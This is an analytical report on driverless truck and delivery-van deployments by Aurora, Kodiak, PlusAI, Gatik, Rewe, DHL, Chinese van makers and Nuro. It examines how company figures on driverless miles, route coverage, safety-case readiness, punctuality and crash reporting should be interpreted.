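Aurora had hauled freight between Dallas and Houston with safety drivers since 2021. On 1 May 2025 it began regular service on the route without safety drivers, for the freight broker Uber Freight and the trucking company Hirschbach Motor Lines. Trucking Dive reported that an observer rode in the back seat but did not operate the truck.

The driver's seat stayed empty for about two weeks. On 16 May, Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, announced that the observer would move into it. Urmson (2025) wrote in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* that PACCAR, which makes Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks, had requested the change "because of certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform". He did not name the parts, and PACCAR declined to comment, according to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again*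 (2025).

Urmson said Aurora was confident that the truck did not need anyone in the seat, because its safety case covered nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests. PACCAR's request could still have been reasonable, because the software depends on the base vehicle's steering and brakes to stop safely, and even millions of software tests would provide little evidence of how long a prototype part lasts.

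It is less clear what the observer could do if a part failed. Urmson wrote that the observer "will not operate the vehicle" and that the system would still do all the driving, including pulling over. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the person could intervene if needed. Both can be true if the observer is told not to drive but can reach working controls. Such a truck is not strictly driverless, because someone aboard can drive it. Someone who expects never to drive would also probably react more slowly than a safety driver with hands just above the wheel.

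### Night, dust and longer routes

Aurora expanded its operations with the observer still in the seat. It approved night driving in July 2025, and its busiest truck later covered nearly 18,000 miles in one month, according to Aurora's *AUR Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). US rules generally limit a truck driver to 70 working hours in 8 days, so a driver who spent all of those hours at 60 mph would cover about 16,000 miles a month.

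By October 2025 Aurora had also opened a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso. It first had to check how the trucks behaved in dust storms, in which its sensors had twice the range of cameras, according to Aurora's *3Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025). The company approved each direction separately because the two sides of a highway have different ramps, slopes and roadworks, so a truck that can drive one way can't necessarily drive back. Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025) reported that the return trip and a 400-mile extension to Phoenix were still awaiting approval that month.

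Aurora expected to finish validating its trucks for rain and heavy wind with its January 2026 software, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*. A desert route suited trucks that couldn't yet drive in rain, but TipRanks' *Aurora Innovation's earnings call progress amid challenges* still listed weather-related delays among the company's problems.

New routes began with supervised trips. According to its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Aurora started supervised runs in February 2026 between Dallas and Laredo, a route of more than 400 miles through Waco, Austin and San Antonio, and aimed to approve it for driverless operation by the end of March. By July, Aurora listed the route as driverless.

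### What Aurora's driverless miles include

Aurora had completed nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026, according to a company announcement reproduced in Phoenix Chamber's *Aurora launches second generation driverless trucks in U.S. to meet customer demand* (2026). The table shows how the total grew and who sat in the driver's seat.

| Date | Total driverless miles | Driver's seat |
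|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | More than 6,000 | Empty |
| Early September 2025 | About 50,000 | Observer |
| October 2025 | 100,000 | Observer |
| January 2026 | More than 250,000 | Observer |
| End of June 2026 | Nearly 440,000 | Observer |

Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) still said that a future fleet would make runs without the observer possible. The driver's seat therefore appears to have been empty for only about 6,000 of the 440,000 miles, or 1.4 percent.

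The remaining miles are good evidence about the software if the observers never touched the controls, but much weaker evidence if an observer prevented even one serious crash. Aurora does not appear to have published how often observers intervened.

Aurora's driverless total also grew more steadily than its expansion might suggest, by roughly 40,000 miles a month between October and January and about 38,000 a month from February to June. Two trucks could cover that monthly distance at the pace of Aurora's busiest one, so many of its other trucks were probably still running with safety drivers. This also explains why the driverless total rose by only about 150,000 miles in the roughly four months when Aurora's trucks covered the half-million miles listed in its application for the warning-beacon exemption.

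### The July 2026 trucks

On 22 July 2026 Aurora launched a new fleet with nobody behind the wheel. The trucks are LT Series tractors from International Motors, to which the engineering company Roush adds duplicate safety systems and Aurora's equipment. They started on the Dallas–Houston route, as Lockridge (2026) reported in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*. Aurora knew this route best, so starting the new trucks there limited how much changed at once. The launch was planned for the second quarter, so it was about three weeks late.

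The new sensors have a range of up to a kilometre, which a truck covers in about 34 seconds at 65 mph. Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) reports that an Aurora employee may sometimes ride in the back on longer routes to help with roadside problems. A company spokeswoman said these employees do not observe the driving. A technician aboard could deal with a blown tyre in the desert much sooner than one sent from a depot, but Aurora would lose some of the savings from removing the driver.

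PACCAR's chief executive, Preston Feight, said on 28 July that the company still did not plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Volvo, which also builds trucks with Aurora's system, plans to start driverless runs in early 2027. Whether a truck with Aurora's software has someone in the driver's seat therefore depends partly on who built the truck.

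### Trucks in service and trucks promised

Aurora had five driverless trucks in regular service in October 2025. On 29 July 2026 Urmson said 25 trucks were operating and "a handful" of them were the new Internationals, so the 25 can't all have been running with an empty driver's seat.

Urmson expected to have 20 to 25 International trucks in operation by the end of September. On 28 October, however, Aurora said it had built more than 20 driverless trucks and was about to add them to the fleet, according to Land Line. Supply delays and component checks had slowed assembly, finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026) reported. In early December, the German investor article *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026) still put the number of trucks built or already in the fleet at more than 20.

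Aurora aims to have 200 driverless trucks in operation by the end of 2026. It expected production to reach 20 a week in early December. Even if Roush reached that rate on 1 December, it would build only about 90 trucks that month. Adding the 25 trucks operating in July and the roughly 20 awaiting delivery in October would bring the fleet to about 135. Aurora would need many more trucks from November's production to reach 200.

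The larger numbers are even less certain. Aurora aims to have 30,000 driverless trucks on the road by 2030, and Charger Logistics has made a non-binding agreement to take up to 500. Aurora lost $270 million on revenue of $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, so it has a strong reason to persuade investors that rapid growth is close.

### Kodiak's oilfield trucks

Kodiak removed the person from the cab before Aurora did, but in a place with much less traffic. Since December 2024, its system has driven trucks with nobody aboard in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of West Texas and New Mexico. The trucks carry sand along private industrial roads to drilling sites. Thirty-five were running at the end of June 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). At that point, Kodiak had many more trucks running with nobody aboard than Aurora did.

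The oilfield work is good preparation for operating without a driver because Kodiak has to inspect the trucks, detect faults remotely and send someone when one breaks down. The work is weaker evidence that the trucks can handle interstate traffic, where cars merge in front of them and a broken-down vehicle may be stopped in their lane. Kodiak plans to use the same core system on highways, but it has to test many of its safety claims again at higher speeds.

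### Kodiak on the highway

On public highways, Kodiak has continued to use safety drivers. On 8 September 2026 it completed its first delivery for Charger USA on a 435-mile route between Dallas and Laredo, according to The Trucker's *Kodiak AI and Charger USA launch autonomous trucking between Dallas and Laredo*. By October it was running three Texas routes every day for several trucking companies. Its chief executive, Don Burnette, called these operations pilot projects, according to UA.News' *Kodiak to supply DTL with 75 driverless trucks for US highways*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

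Kodiak also expanded into California, where it received a permit on 13 August to test with a safety driver, as Truckers News' *Kodiak receives permit for autonomous truck testing in California* (2026) reported. The next month, one of its trucks carried perishable goods about 225 miles from Fresno to Los Angeles with a safety driver aboard. California requires 500,000 supervised miles before a company can apply to remove the safety driver from a heavy truck, so Kodiak is likely to go driverless on Texas highways much sooner than in California.

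In late September, Kodiak said its trucks were completing the Dallas–Houston run without the safety observer taking control, and that it would remove the observer by the end of the year (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks*, 2026). Kodiak's observer is effectively a safety driver because they can take over, whereas Aurora's observer was not supposed to drive.

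A run without a takeover is encouraging, but the route is only about 240 miles long. If the software needed a human takeover once every 10,000 miles on average, about 98 percent of runs would still finish without one. The claim would be much stronger if Kodiak reported how many runs in a row had finished without a takeover, and how many runs had needed one.

Kodiak planned to start driverless runs on this route in December 2026, carrying goods for IKEA. On 1 December, *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) described the company as close to its first driverless highway runs.

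### The Temple to Laredo trial

PlusAI began its trial with International and Ryder in November 2025. International's trucks carry Ryder's existing freight between Temple and Laredo in Texas, on the customers' normal schedules. According to FreightWaves' *International, PlusAI and Ryder launch autonomous trial on Texas lane*, the partners chose the lane because it is long and has many roadworks. International owns the trucks and, to keep control of safety, set up its own licensed trucking company to run them with its own safety drivers.

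The partners reported that every delivery arrived on time and that the system drove about 92 percent of the route. They also said that pre-trip inspections took less than 30 minutes and that fuel efficiency was better than they had expected.

On-time delivery helps Ryder judge whether the trucks can keep to a schedule, but it is weak evidence about the automation because a safety driver who takes over at a difficult junction can still deliver the load on time. The number of trips also matters, and FreightWaves doesn't give it. After 20 punctual trips, the true rate of late deliveries could still be as high as 14 percent, while after 200 it would probably be below 1.5 percent.

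The partners give different impressions of how soon they can remove the driver. Amisha Vadalia of PlusAI said it was a matter of months, but International expects to finish certifying a truck with duplicate safety systems by the end of 2027. James Cooper, International's head of autonomous solutions, thinks 2028 will be the turning point for driverless fleets with factory support. Aurora already runs the same model without a driver because Roush adds the duplicate systems after the truck leaves the factory. Building them in at the factory takes longer to arrange but should make it easier to produce thousands of trucks.

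PlusAI said in a statement on 3 December 2026 that its system was still hauling freight in Texas with a safety driver, according to *PlusAI and T2 Partner on Autonomous Trucks in Japan* (Business News This Week).

### What 92 percent coverage measures

Route coverage is the share of a trip that the system drives. The route from Temple to Laredo is roughly 300 miles long, so if the partners measure coverage by distance, 92 percent coverage means the system drives about 276 miles and the safety driver about 24.

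Coverage doesn't distinguish planned from unplanned manual driving, so those 24 miles could have several explanations. The driver might always handle the streets near the terminals, or take over in roadworks that the system isn't ready for. Some of the miles might also follow an emergency in which the driver had to correct the software.

It therefore can't show how often a human prevented a crash. The table compares two hypothetical trucks on a 300-mile route.

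| | Truck A | Truck B |
|---|---|---|
| Driven by the system | 276 miles | 297 miles |
| Driven by hand | 24 miles, all planned | 3 miles, after six emergency takeovers |
| Route coverage | 92 percent | 99 percent |
| Crashes the driver prevented | None | Up to six |

Truck B has the better coverage but would be far more dangerous without its driver. Emergency takeovers barely affect the coverage percentage because they can be so short. A driver who brakes for 2 seconds at 65 mph and then hands back control has driven only 58 metres by hand, about 0.01 percent of the route.

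Coverage is more useful for planning because it gives a rough idea of how much of the route the developer still has to automate. Where the manual miles fall can matter more than how many there are. If all 24 manual miles are at the ends of the route, a company could build transfer yards beside the highway and have local drivers take the trailers from there. But if 5 of them are in the middle, the truck can't complete the trip without a driver.

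### What a readiness percentage measures

Kodiak publishes a different percentage, the Autonomy Readiness Measure, which is the share of the claims and evidence in its highway safety case that Kodiak considers "materially complete". The figure was 84 percent in February. Kodiak AI (2026) announced in September that it had reached 93 percent, and it rose to 96 percent by the end of that month.

A score of 93 percent measures progress through a list of work, not how close the truck is to being safe enough or what share of situations it can handle. The score can help managers decide what to do next, but it gives every item the same weight, regardless of importance.

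Suppose a company must support four claims to show that its truck will stop for a person on the road at night, and it has finished three. This part of its safety case is 75 percent complete, but if the missing claim is that the sensors detect the person, the company hasn't yet shown that the truck would stop.

The last few percent may also take longer than the earlier ones. Kodiak said in September that most of the remaining work was final engineering verification and validation. If a late test reveals a fault, engineers may have to change the software and repeat tests for claims they had already marked complete. The percentage of completed claims could then fall even though the company had learned something important about the truck.

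PlusAI also said that its safety case was "over 90%" complete. The two companies' percentages are not comparable, because each company writes its own list of claims and decides when an item is finished. Confirmation from an outside assessor that the list is adequate would add much more confidence than a rise from 93 to 96 percent.

### Which limits each company relaxed first

The three companies differ mainly in when they took the person out of the driver's seat.

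| Developer | First stage | Later stages | Highway driver's seat in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Driverless launch on one highway route | Night, then a desert route, then rain and wind, then a busier route through cities, mostly with an observer | Empty on the International trucks |
| Kodiak | Empty cabs on private roads | Supervised highway freight in Texas, then in California | Safety driver |
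| PlusAI | Supervised freight on a difficult highway route | Further software releases on the same route | Safety driver |

The order of Aurora's stages produced highway experience quickly, and PACCAR's request made the rollout more cautious than Aurora had intended. By the time the observer left, the system had driven at night and over long distances. However, Aurora changed trucks at the same time, and some of the earlier experience may not carry over because the new trucks have different sensors, brakes and steering from the Peterbilts that covered most of the earlier miles.

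Kodiak's sequence limits the harm that an early mistake could do, since the first trucks without anyone aboard met few other road users. The disadvantage is that when the driverless trucks move to Interstate 45, they will face higher speeds and far more traffic at the same time. The supervised highway runs reduce this risk, but only if Kodiak honestly counts how often its safety drivers were needed.

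PlusAI has kept a person aboard while testing on harder roads. Its latest software added night driving and improved how the trucks handle roadworks, which are common on the Temple–Laredo lane. Keeping a person aboard is the most cautious approach on public roads, but it provides no direct evidence of how the operation would run without a driver. Unlike Aurora, Kodiak and PlusAI do not appear to have published dates for rain and night approval, so it is hard to compare how quickly the companies relaxed those limits.

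### What crash reports add

Nearly all the figures for these fleets, including driverless miles, on-time deliveries, route coverage and readiness, come from the companies themselves. The figures may be accurate, but the companies choose which ones to publish, and all three have reason to impress investors. Aurora and Kodiak are publicly traded, and PlusAI was preparing to go public.

Outsiders can check some of what the trucks do. Aurora (2025), for example, launched a public livestream that shows how its trucks behave on ordinary trips. Rare errors would be very hard to find that way, because Aurora's 440,000 driverless miles, driven at 60 mph, would take more than 7,000 hours to watch.

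Aurora's safety claims also depend on how it assigns blame. In its October 2025 letter, Aurora reported no collisions "attributed" to its system in the first 100,000 driverless miles. TipRanks described this as a flawless safety record, but if a truck brakes sharply for a shadow and a car hits it from behind, Aurora might attribute the crash to the car's driver. Even an ordinary fleet of human-driven trucks would have about an 85 percent chance of covering 100,000 miles without a police-recorded crash.

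Crash reports to NHTSA are a useful check because companies must file them for qualifying crashes regardless of fault. They include a description of the crash, the vehicle's speed and any injuries. They also list the type of operator, which would help separate Aurora's runs with an observer from those without one.

The companies still write these reports, and they can ask NHTSA to keep parts of the description confidential. The reports also don't include the miles each fleet has driven, so calculating a crash rate means relying on the company's own mileage figures. If a safety driver prevents a collision, there is no crash to report. Because the reporting order covers only publicly accessible roads, it would generally miss crashes on the private oilfield roads where Kodiak has most of its driverless experience.

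## How short-route trucks and delivery vans were automated

A developer can make the driving task easier by limiting where a vehicle goes, how fast it travels, or both. Gatik, a US company founded in 2017, mainly limits the route. Its box trucks use highways and city streets, but only between warehouses, factories and shops in networks the company already knows. Zelos and Neolix in China and Nuro in the United States built small, slow vans with no cab. The German supermarket chain Rewe is testing automation in a van for home deliveries, where much of the work begins after the van has parked.

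### What a short, fixed route changes

PepsiCo is Gatik's best-documented customer. Gatik's routes for PepsiCo include one of about 4 miles from a Phoenix distribution centre to a Walmart and one of 14 miles between a Gatorade bottling plant and a storage facility, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. A truck that drove the 14-mile route eight times a day would pass each junction about 2,400 times in a 300-day year. Gatik's engineers can therefore learn which traffic lights are hard to see in the evening glare and where other trucks usually double-park.

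Driving the same route repeatedly helps less with hazards that have little to do with the route. A child can run into the road on a street the truck has driven 2,000 times, and the software still has to recognise the child and brake.

Short routes also make breakdowns easier to handle. No point on a 14-mile route is more than 7 miles from the nearer end, so a technician driving from there at 30 mph could reach the truck within about 14 minutes. A truck that breaks down halfway between Dallas and Houston is about 120 miles from either city, nearly two hours away at 65 mph.

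These advantages shrink as the customer adds stops. Gatik (2026) announced that PepsiCo can add or remove stops and change routes as its daily needs change. Suppose one depot serves 20 shops. If each truck goes to one shop and returns, Gatik has to check 20 routes. If trucks can visit the shops in any order, it also has to check the 190 possible links between pairs of shops, although many of these share the same roads, so checking them takes less work than checking 190 separate routes.

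### How Gatik emptied the cab

Gatik began automated deliveries for Walmart in 2019 on a route of about 2 miles in Bentonville, Arkansas, with a safety driver at the wheel. In 2021 it moved the safety driver to the passenger seat, where they could still stop the truck. FreightWaves described this service as fully driverless and said Gatik had removed the safety driver.

The person aboard can prevent some crashes by stopping the truck, but can't easily steer around an obstacle. This arrangement is a sensible intermediate step before running with nobody aboard. Tech Brew (2024) reported in October that, three years after the Arkansas launch, Gatik was still having its safety case assessed for "freight-only" runs, the industry's term for trips without a human safety operator in the vehicle. PepsiCo's driverless runs began in June 2025, after a few years with safety drivers.

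Gatik's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026) describes for police and firefighters the ways a truck they encounter may be staffed. An operator may be driving or supervising from behind the wheel. A "delivery specialist" may be in the passenger seat, or Gatik's staff may be following in a chase vehicle. In freight-only mode, nobody is in the truck, and remote supervisors monitor it from a local hub.

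Gatik's remote supervisors make high-level decisions when a truck sends a request, which the company says happens only in highly unusual cases. They can also order a truck to stop. According to FreightWaves, each supervisor oversees several trucks and never drives them remotely on public roads. The trucks also need a supervisor's support to follow a police officer's hand signals.

After a collision, a Gatik truck brakes to a stop and stays there until Gatik's roadside team or the emergency services reach it. If the truck still works, a member of the roadside team gets in and drives it away. Apeksha Kumavat, Gatik's chief engineer, told the Journal that future trucks won't technically need a steering wheel or a cab. Removing them would save weight and space, but Gatik would lose its simplest way to clear a stopped truck from the road.

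### PepsiCo's 41 trucks

The Journal reported in June 2026 that PepsiCo was running 35 driverless trucks in Arizona, five in Texas and one in Arkansas. Gatik's announcement on 8 June names the three states but does not give the number of trucks. According to FreightWaves, the trucks serve about 250 retail locations, or roughly six per truck.

This was announced as the largest commercial deployment of autonomous freight to date. Neolix and Zelos each had thousands of delivery vans in China by the end of 2025, so the claim is plausible only if it excludes smaller vehicles. Gatik's chief executive, Gautam Narang, also told FreightWaves he believed Gatik was the only trucking company running trucks without a driver or an observer, but Kodiak was running 35 trucks that way on private roads in the West Texas oilfields that month.

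Most of the PepsiCo trucks are in Arizona, where companies certify themselves before they operate without a driver. The truck in the Journal's report weighs 26,000 pounds, so California would classify it as heavy and require a million test miles and a safety case from Gatik before commercial driverless service. In Arizona, no state regulator had to approve the evidence before the trucks ran without a driver, though that doesn't make them unsafe.

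### What "99 percent on time" leaves out

The 99 percent figure in the Journal's report excludes delays that PepsiCo considers uncontrollable, such as those caused by weather and traffic. Gatik's announcement gives "more than 98%" across all its operations, not just those for PepsiCo, and doesn't mention exclusions. FreightWaves attributes a 99 percent record to Gatik as a whole.

Exclusions can change the on-time rate a great deal. Suppose trucks make 1,000 deliveries and 40 are late, 30 of them because of weather or traffic. The on-time rate for all deliveries is 96 percent. If the company excludes those 30, 960 of the remaining 970 are on time, or about 99 percent.

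Excluding traffic delays may be fair when comparing a driverless truck with a human driver, since traffic delays both, but excluding weather delays is harder to justify. If a storm stops the automation but a human could have driven through it slowly, the delay results from removing the driver. Jim Farrell, PepsiCo's senior vice president of supply chain, said that driverless trucks are more reliable than human drivers, but the Journal gives no on-time rate for PepsiCo's human drivers on the same routes.

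### What "no accidents" leaves out

PepsiCo told the Journal that the trucks had not had any accidents on public roads. Gatik's announcement mentions only a "strong safety record". PepsiCo's statement doesn't cover warehouse yards or loading docks, where a truck that reverses several times a day could easily scrape a wall or another vehicle.

Federal crash reports provide a partial check. Gatik is one of the companies that must file them. When the requirement began in 2021, Work Truck reported that companies could be fined up to $22,992 per violation per day for failing to respond. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, lists one Gatik report for June 2026.

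That report doesn't prove PepsiCo wrong. The list doesn't show how serious the crash was, who caused it, or whose goods the truck was carrying. Gatik has other American customers, which it declined to name to the Journal, and the crash may have happened after PepsiCo made its statement. Still, PepsiCo's claim would probably be false if it covered all of Gatik's trucks through June.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also has gaps. On 16 June 2025 the agency added a property-damage threshold for reporting less severe crashes involving automated driving, so companies no longer have to report the most minor ones. PepsiCo's driverless runs began that same month, so the looser rule covers nearly all of their record. Companies don't have to report their mileage or fleet size either.

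In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) counted 1,493 crashes in federal data with automated driving engaged from July 2021 to June 2025. Only 37 involved heavy vehicles, mostly because few automated trucks were on the road compared with robotaxis.

PepsiCo's record is encouraging, but many fleets with ordinary drivers could match a year without a crash. If PepsiCo's fleet averaged 20 trucks as it grew, each driving 100 miles a day for 300 days, it would have covered roughly 600,000 miles. At the national rate of about 160 trucks in police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, an ordinary fleet would have a 38 percent chance of driving that far without one. The true chance may be lower because city streets have more crashes per mile than highways.

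Thomas Black, a Bloomberg columnist, got much the same impression from a single trip. In *Driverless trucks can save lives on America's roads* (Black, 2026), he describes riding 8 miles between two shops in Denison, Texas, with Kumavat beside him and nobody behind the wheel. The truck slowed for a pedestrian on the shoulder, and nothing else of note happened. One such trip is weak evidence of safety, because even if a truck crashed once in every 1,000 trips, 999 of them would end without a crash.

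### Groceries to the door in Bochum

Rewe's pilot in the German city of Bochum uses a Volkswagen ID. Buzz that the Swiss company Loxo has modified to drive itself on city streets. Morris reported for the electric-vehicle site EVMagz that a safety driver supervises the driving during the six-month trial and then carries the groceries to the customer's door. Rewe plans the routes manually and controls them through its online shopping systems, so customers notice little difference from an ordinary delivery.

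The pilot saves no labour while the safety driver is aboard, but it is a cheap way to gain experience because Rewe would have had to pay someone to make the deliveries anyway, and that person can also supervise the software. Getting out every few minutes may help the driver stay alert, because it breaks up the long, uneventful stretches that make automation hard to monitor.

Combining delivery and supervision also has risks. A worker who is running late may carry a heavy crate up four flights of stairs, get back into the van and start supervising while still out of breath and thinking about the next address. Uber also gave one person two jobs before the crash in Tempe, but its safety driver had to record events while the car was moving, whereas Rewe's worker can carry crates after the van has parked.

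Loxo's system is meant to reach Level 4, so the van could eventually run without a safety driver. Rewe would then lose the person who takes the shopping inside. Neither company appears to have published how often the safety driver intervened or how long the deliveries took.

### The work left when nobody has to drive

A delivery driver does several jobs that have little to do with the road.

| Task | What a person does now | What happens if the van arrives alone |
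|---|---|---|
| Loading | Puts the orders in the right sequence and secures them | Warehouse staff must do all of it, and nobody aboard can move a fallen crate |
| Finding the address | Looks for the right entrance, bell and flat | The van reaches the kerb, and the customer has to find the van |
| Stairs | Carries the goods up | The customer carries them, which may be impossible for an elderly or disabled person |
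| Signatures and age checks | Checks who is receiving the goods | The operator needs a code, an app or a remote check |
| Returns | Inspects and loads returned goods | The customer loads them, and staff inspect them later |
| Nobody at home | Tries a neighbour or leaves a note | The van waits or takes the goods back |

Suppose each grocery delivery takes 9 minutes of driving and 6 minutes of parking, carrying and handing over, so one worker completes four deliveries an hour. If the van drives itself but the worker still rides along, the worker still completes four. The worker might use the driving time to sort orders or answer customers, but Rewe would still pay for the full hour.

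An operator could instead keep the worker in one neighbourhood and send driverless vans to meet them. If the worker needs 4 minutes to walk or cycle between addresses, each delivery takes 10 minutes of their time, which cuts labour per delivery by a third. This works only if customers live close together and the vans arrive in the right order.

The remaining option is to have customers unload the van themselves, as Colruyt does in Leuven. The company then doesn't have to pay workers to carry the goods, but some customers will want a lower delivery fee in return.

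Gatik avoids most of these problems because it delivers to businesses. A PepsiCo truck brings a full load to a place that already has staff and often a dock, and a box truck can back straight in with no trailer to unhook. At shops, PepsiCo employees meet the trucks and unload them. Many of PepsiCo's delivery drivers were already sales representatives too, and the company says they have more time with shop owners when they don't have to travel with the truck.

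PepsiCo expects to keep some drivers and retrain them to manage the equipment, coordinate the people who go to the shops, or do the unloading. It also expects to hire fewer drivers as it grows. It presents this as adding capacity, but for people who would have applied for those jobs, the effect is much the same as a cut.

### Slow vehicles in Singapore

DHL runs Zelos vehicles between buildings on its logistics campus in Singapore. Wasson's *DHL transitions Zelostech autonomous vehicles to live Singapore hub ops* reports that employees load each vehicle with up to three pallets or 1.5 tons, send it off with a mobile app, and unload it at the other end. Each vehicle averages 40 trips and 28 kilometres a day, or 700 metres per trip.

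Automating campus vehicles could save money even if the software drove no better than a cautious beginner, because a driver would spend most of each shift waiting for someone to load or unload. The vehicles operate around the clock, but covering 28 kilometres at 20 km/h takes only 1.4 hours.

The Zelos vehicles cost about half as much to operate as diesel trucks, but the saving doesn't come only from removing the driver. They are also electric, and electricity may be cheaper than diesel for such short trips. A comparison with a small electric van that has a driver would be fairer, but Wasson's report doesn't include one.

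The vehicles may also have plenty of unused capacity. A vehicle carrying three pallets on each of its 40 daily trips would move 120 pallets a day, yet DHL's small fleet moves only dozens in total. Many trips must therefore carry a single pallet or return empty. DHL can accept these trips because an extra trip costs little without a driver. The comparison with diesel trucks would be more useful if it gave the cost per pallet.

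The Singapore service provides less evidence about safety. At 28 kilometres a day, a vehicle covers about 6,350 miles a year and would need nearly 80 years to complete 500,000 miles. Those miles would also provide little evidence about safety on faster roads. Low speed and familiar surroundings probably make a serious crash less likely, but a vehicle loses those advantages when it leaves the site.

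### Neolix and Zelos on Chinese streets

In China, Zelos and its rival Neolix have expanded beyond single sites. Courier companies mainly use the two firms' vans to carry parcels from sorting centres to neighbourhood stations. From there, a person takes each parcel to the door or the customer collects it. The vans replace drivers only on the repetitive middle stretch, much as Gatik's larger vehicles do.

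Local authorities decide which roads the vans may use and how fast they may go, so speed limits vary across the fleet. Remote staff help vans that get stuck. With thousands of vehicles in service, the number of vans each staff member supports greatly affects cost, but neither company appears to publish a figure that outsiders can verify.

The larger gap is in crash data, because China doesn't appear to publish crash reports by company as NHTSA does. Its fleets are big enough to settle questions that American fleets have driven too few miles to settle. If 5,000 vans each drove 60 kilometres a day, they would cover about 750,000 miles in four days, more than PepsiCo's trucks would in the hypothetical year above. A few months of crash and mileage data would give a good estimate of how often the vans hit something, though they drive more slowly than trucks on a highway.

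A large fleet is decent evidence that customers find the vans useful and affordable, but weaker evidence that the vans are safe, because low running costs can make a service attractive even if minor collisions are common.

### Nuro's pods and the federal exemption

Nuro designed its R2 pod to carry groceries and takeaway meals at up to 25 mph, with no room for a person. Because the pod had no occupants to protect, Nuro's engineers could make the front softer for pedestrians, and the software could brake hard without throwing anyone forward.

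US vehicle standards were written for vehicles with people inside. In February 2020 NHTSA exempted Nuro's R2 delivery pod from rules on mirrors, the windscreen and the reversing camera, the agency's first such exemption for an automated vehicle. It allowed Nuro to build up to 5,000 pods over two years. The exemption covered equipment that only a human driver would use, and didn't certify that the software could drive safely. California gave Nuro a deployment permit later that year.

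Nuro later ran trials with companies such as Kroger and Domino's, in which customers entered a code to open a compartment. It built far fewer than 5,000 pods. In 2022 it announced a bigger pod that could reach 45 mph, but in 2023 it cut staff, delayed production and paused its commercial expansion to save money. In 2024 it began offering its driving software to carmakers and transport companies instead. The Next Web reports that Uber is testing a Lucid Gravity robotaxi with Nuro in San Francisco.

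The exemption and the state permit had removed two major legal obstacles, so cost better explains Nuro's retreat from delivery. For example, a pod that cost $100,000, lasted five years and needed $30,000 a year for insurance, maintenance and remote staff would cost about $167 a day over 300 working days a year. To cover this, each delivery would have to bring in nearly $17 at 10 deliveries a day, or about $4 at 40. These figures exclude software development, which was Nuro's main expense.

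Licensing spreads the development cost over many more vehicles. If a company spends $200 million a year on software, the cost is $200,000 per vehicle in a fleet of 1,000 and $2,000 per vehicle in a fleet of 100,000. A robotaxi can also earn money on most of its trips, while a grocery pod drives back empty.

Nuro's change of business is weak evidence of how safe its pods were. The California DMV lists a Nuro collision on 2 September 2025, but by then the company was testing its software on other vehicles, and the list includes only the company and the date.

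### Four developers that worked with Walmart

Short-route automation was harder than it looks from the surviving fleets, which get most of the attention. Walmart's trials with several developers between 2019 and 2021 are a fairer sample because Walmart arranged them before anyone knew which developers would last.

| Developer | Planned service | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gatik | From a warehouse to a shop in Arkansas | Went on to driverless service with larger trucks |
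| Nuro | Groceries to homes in Houston | Turned to licensing its software |
| Argo AI, with Ford | Orders to homes in Miami, Austin and Washington | Closed in October 2022 when its backers stopped funding it |
| Cruise | Groceries to homes near Phoenix | Lost its California permits after a serious robotaxi crash in 2023; General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024 |

All three developers that planned to deliver to homes have left the business, and the one that delivered to a shop is still growing. Four companies are too few to prove that home delivery caused the exits. Argo and Cruise spent most of their money on robotaxis and would probably have failed whatever they did for Walmart. Safety problems contributed directly to Cruise's decline, whereas Argo and Nuro mainly ran short of investors.

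The pattern fits the wider industry. In a December 2025 overview, S&P Global found that after early hype, automated last-mile delivery had settled on campuses, controlled districts, shuttles between businesses, and fixed routes for groceries and convenience shops. According to the overview, it works best where speeds are low and people behave predictably around the vehicle.

### How the limits compare

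The table compares the main cases by the limits that matter most to an operator.

| Operation | Speed | Freedom of route | Who unloads | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatik for PepsiCo | City and highway speeds | A network of about 250 known shops | PepsiCo employees at shops | Remote supervisors, each with several trucks |
| Rewe and Loxo | City speeds | Home addresses, on routes planned manually | The safety driver | The same safety driver, aboard |
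| DHL in Singapore | Low | Short trips between buildings on one campus | Staff at the destination | Staff who dispatch and track vehicles by app |
| Neolix and Zelos in China | Set locally | Mostly from sorting centres to parcel stations | Staff at the station | Remote staff |
| Nuro's R2 | Up to 25 mph | Homes in a mapped area | The customer | Remote staff |

Low speeds and fixed routes reduce different risks. A vehicle that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 21 metres to stop from 25 mph and 38 metres from 35 mph, so a slow van has more chances to recover from a mistake. A fixed route makes some mistakes less likely, but a PepsiCo truck that crashes on a highway hits as hard as any other 26,000-pound truck. Gatik therefore needs much stronger safety evidence than DHL, even though both fleets repeat their routes.

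Driverless trucks also depend on someone being ready at the destination. If a truck arrives 20 minutes late and two employees have nothing else to do, the company pays for 40 minutes of waiting. A driver could have started unloading alone. Punctuality therefore matters more without a driver, which may be one reason PepsiCo and Gatik advertise their on-time rates so prominently.
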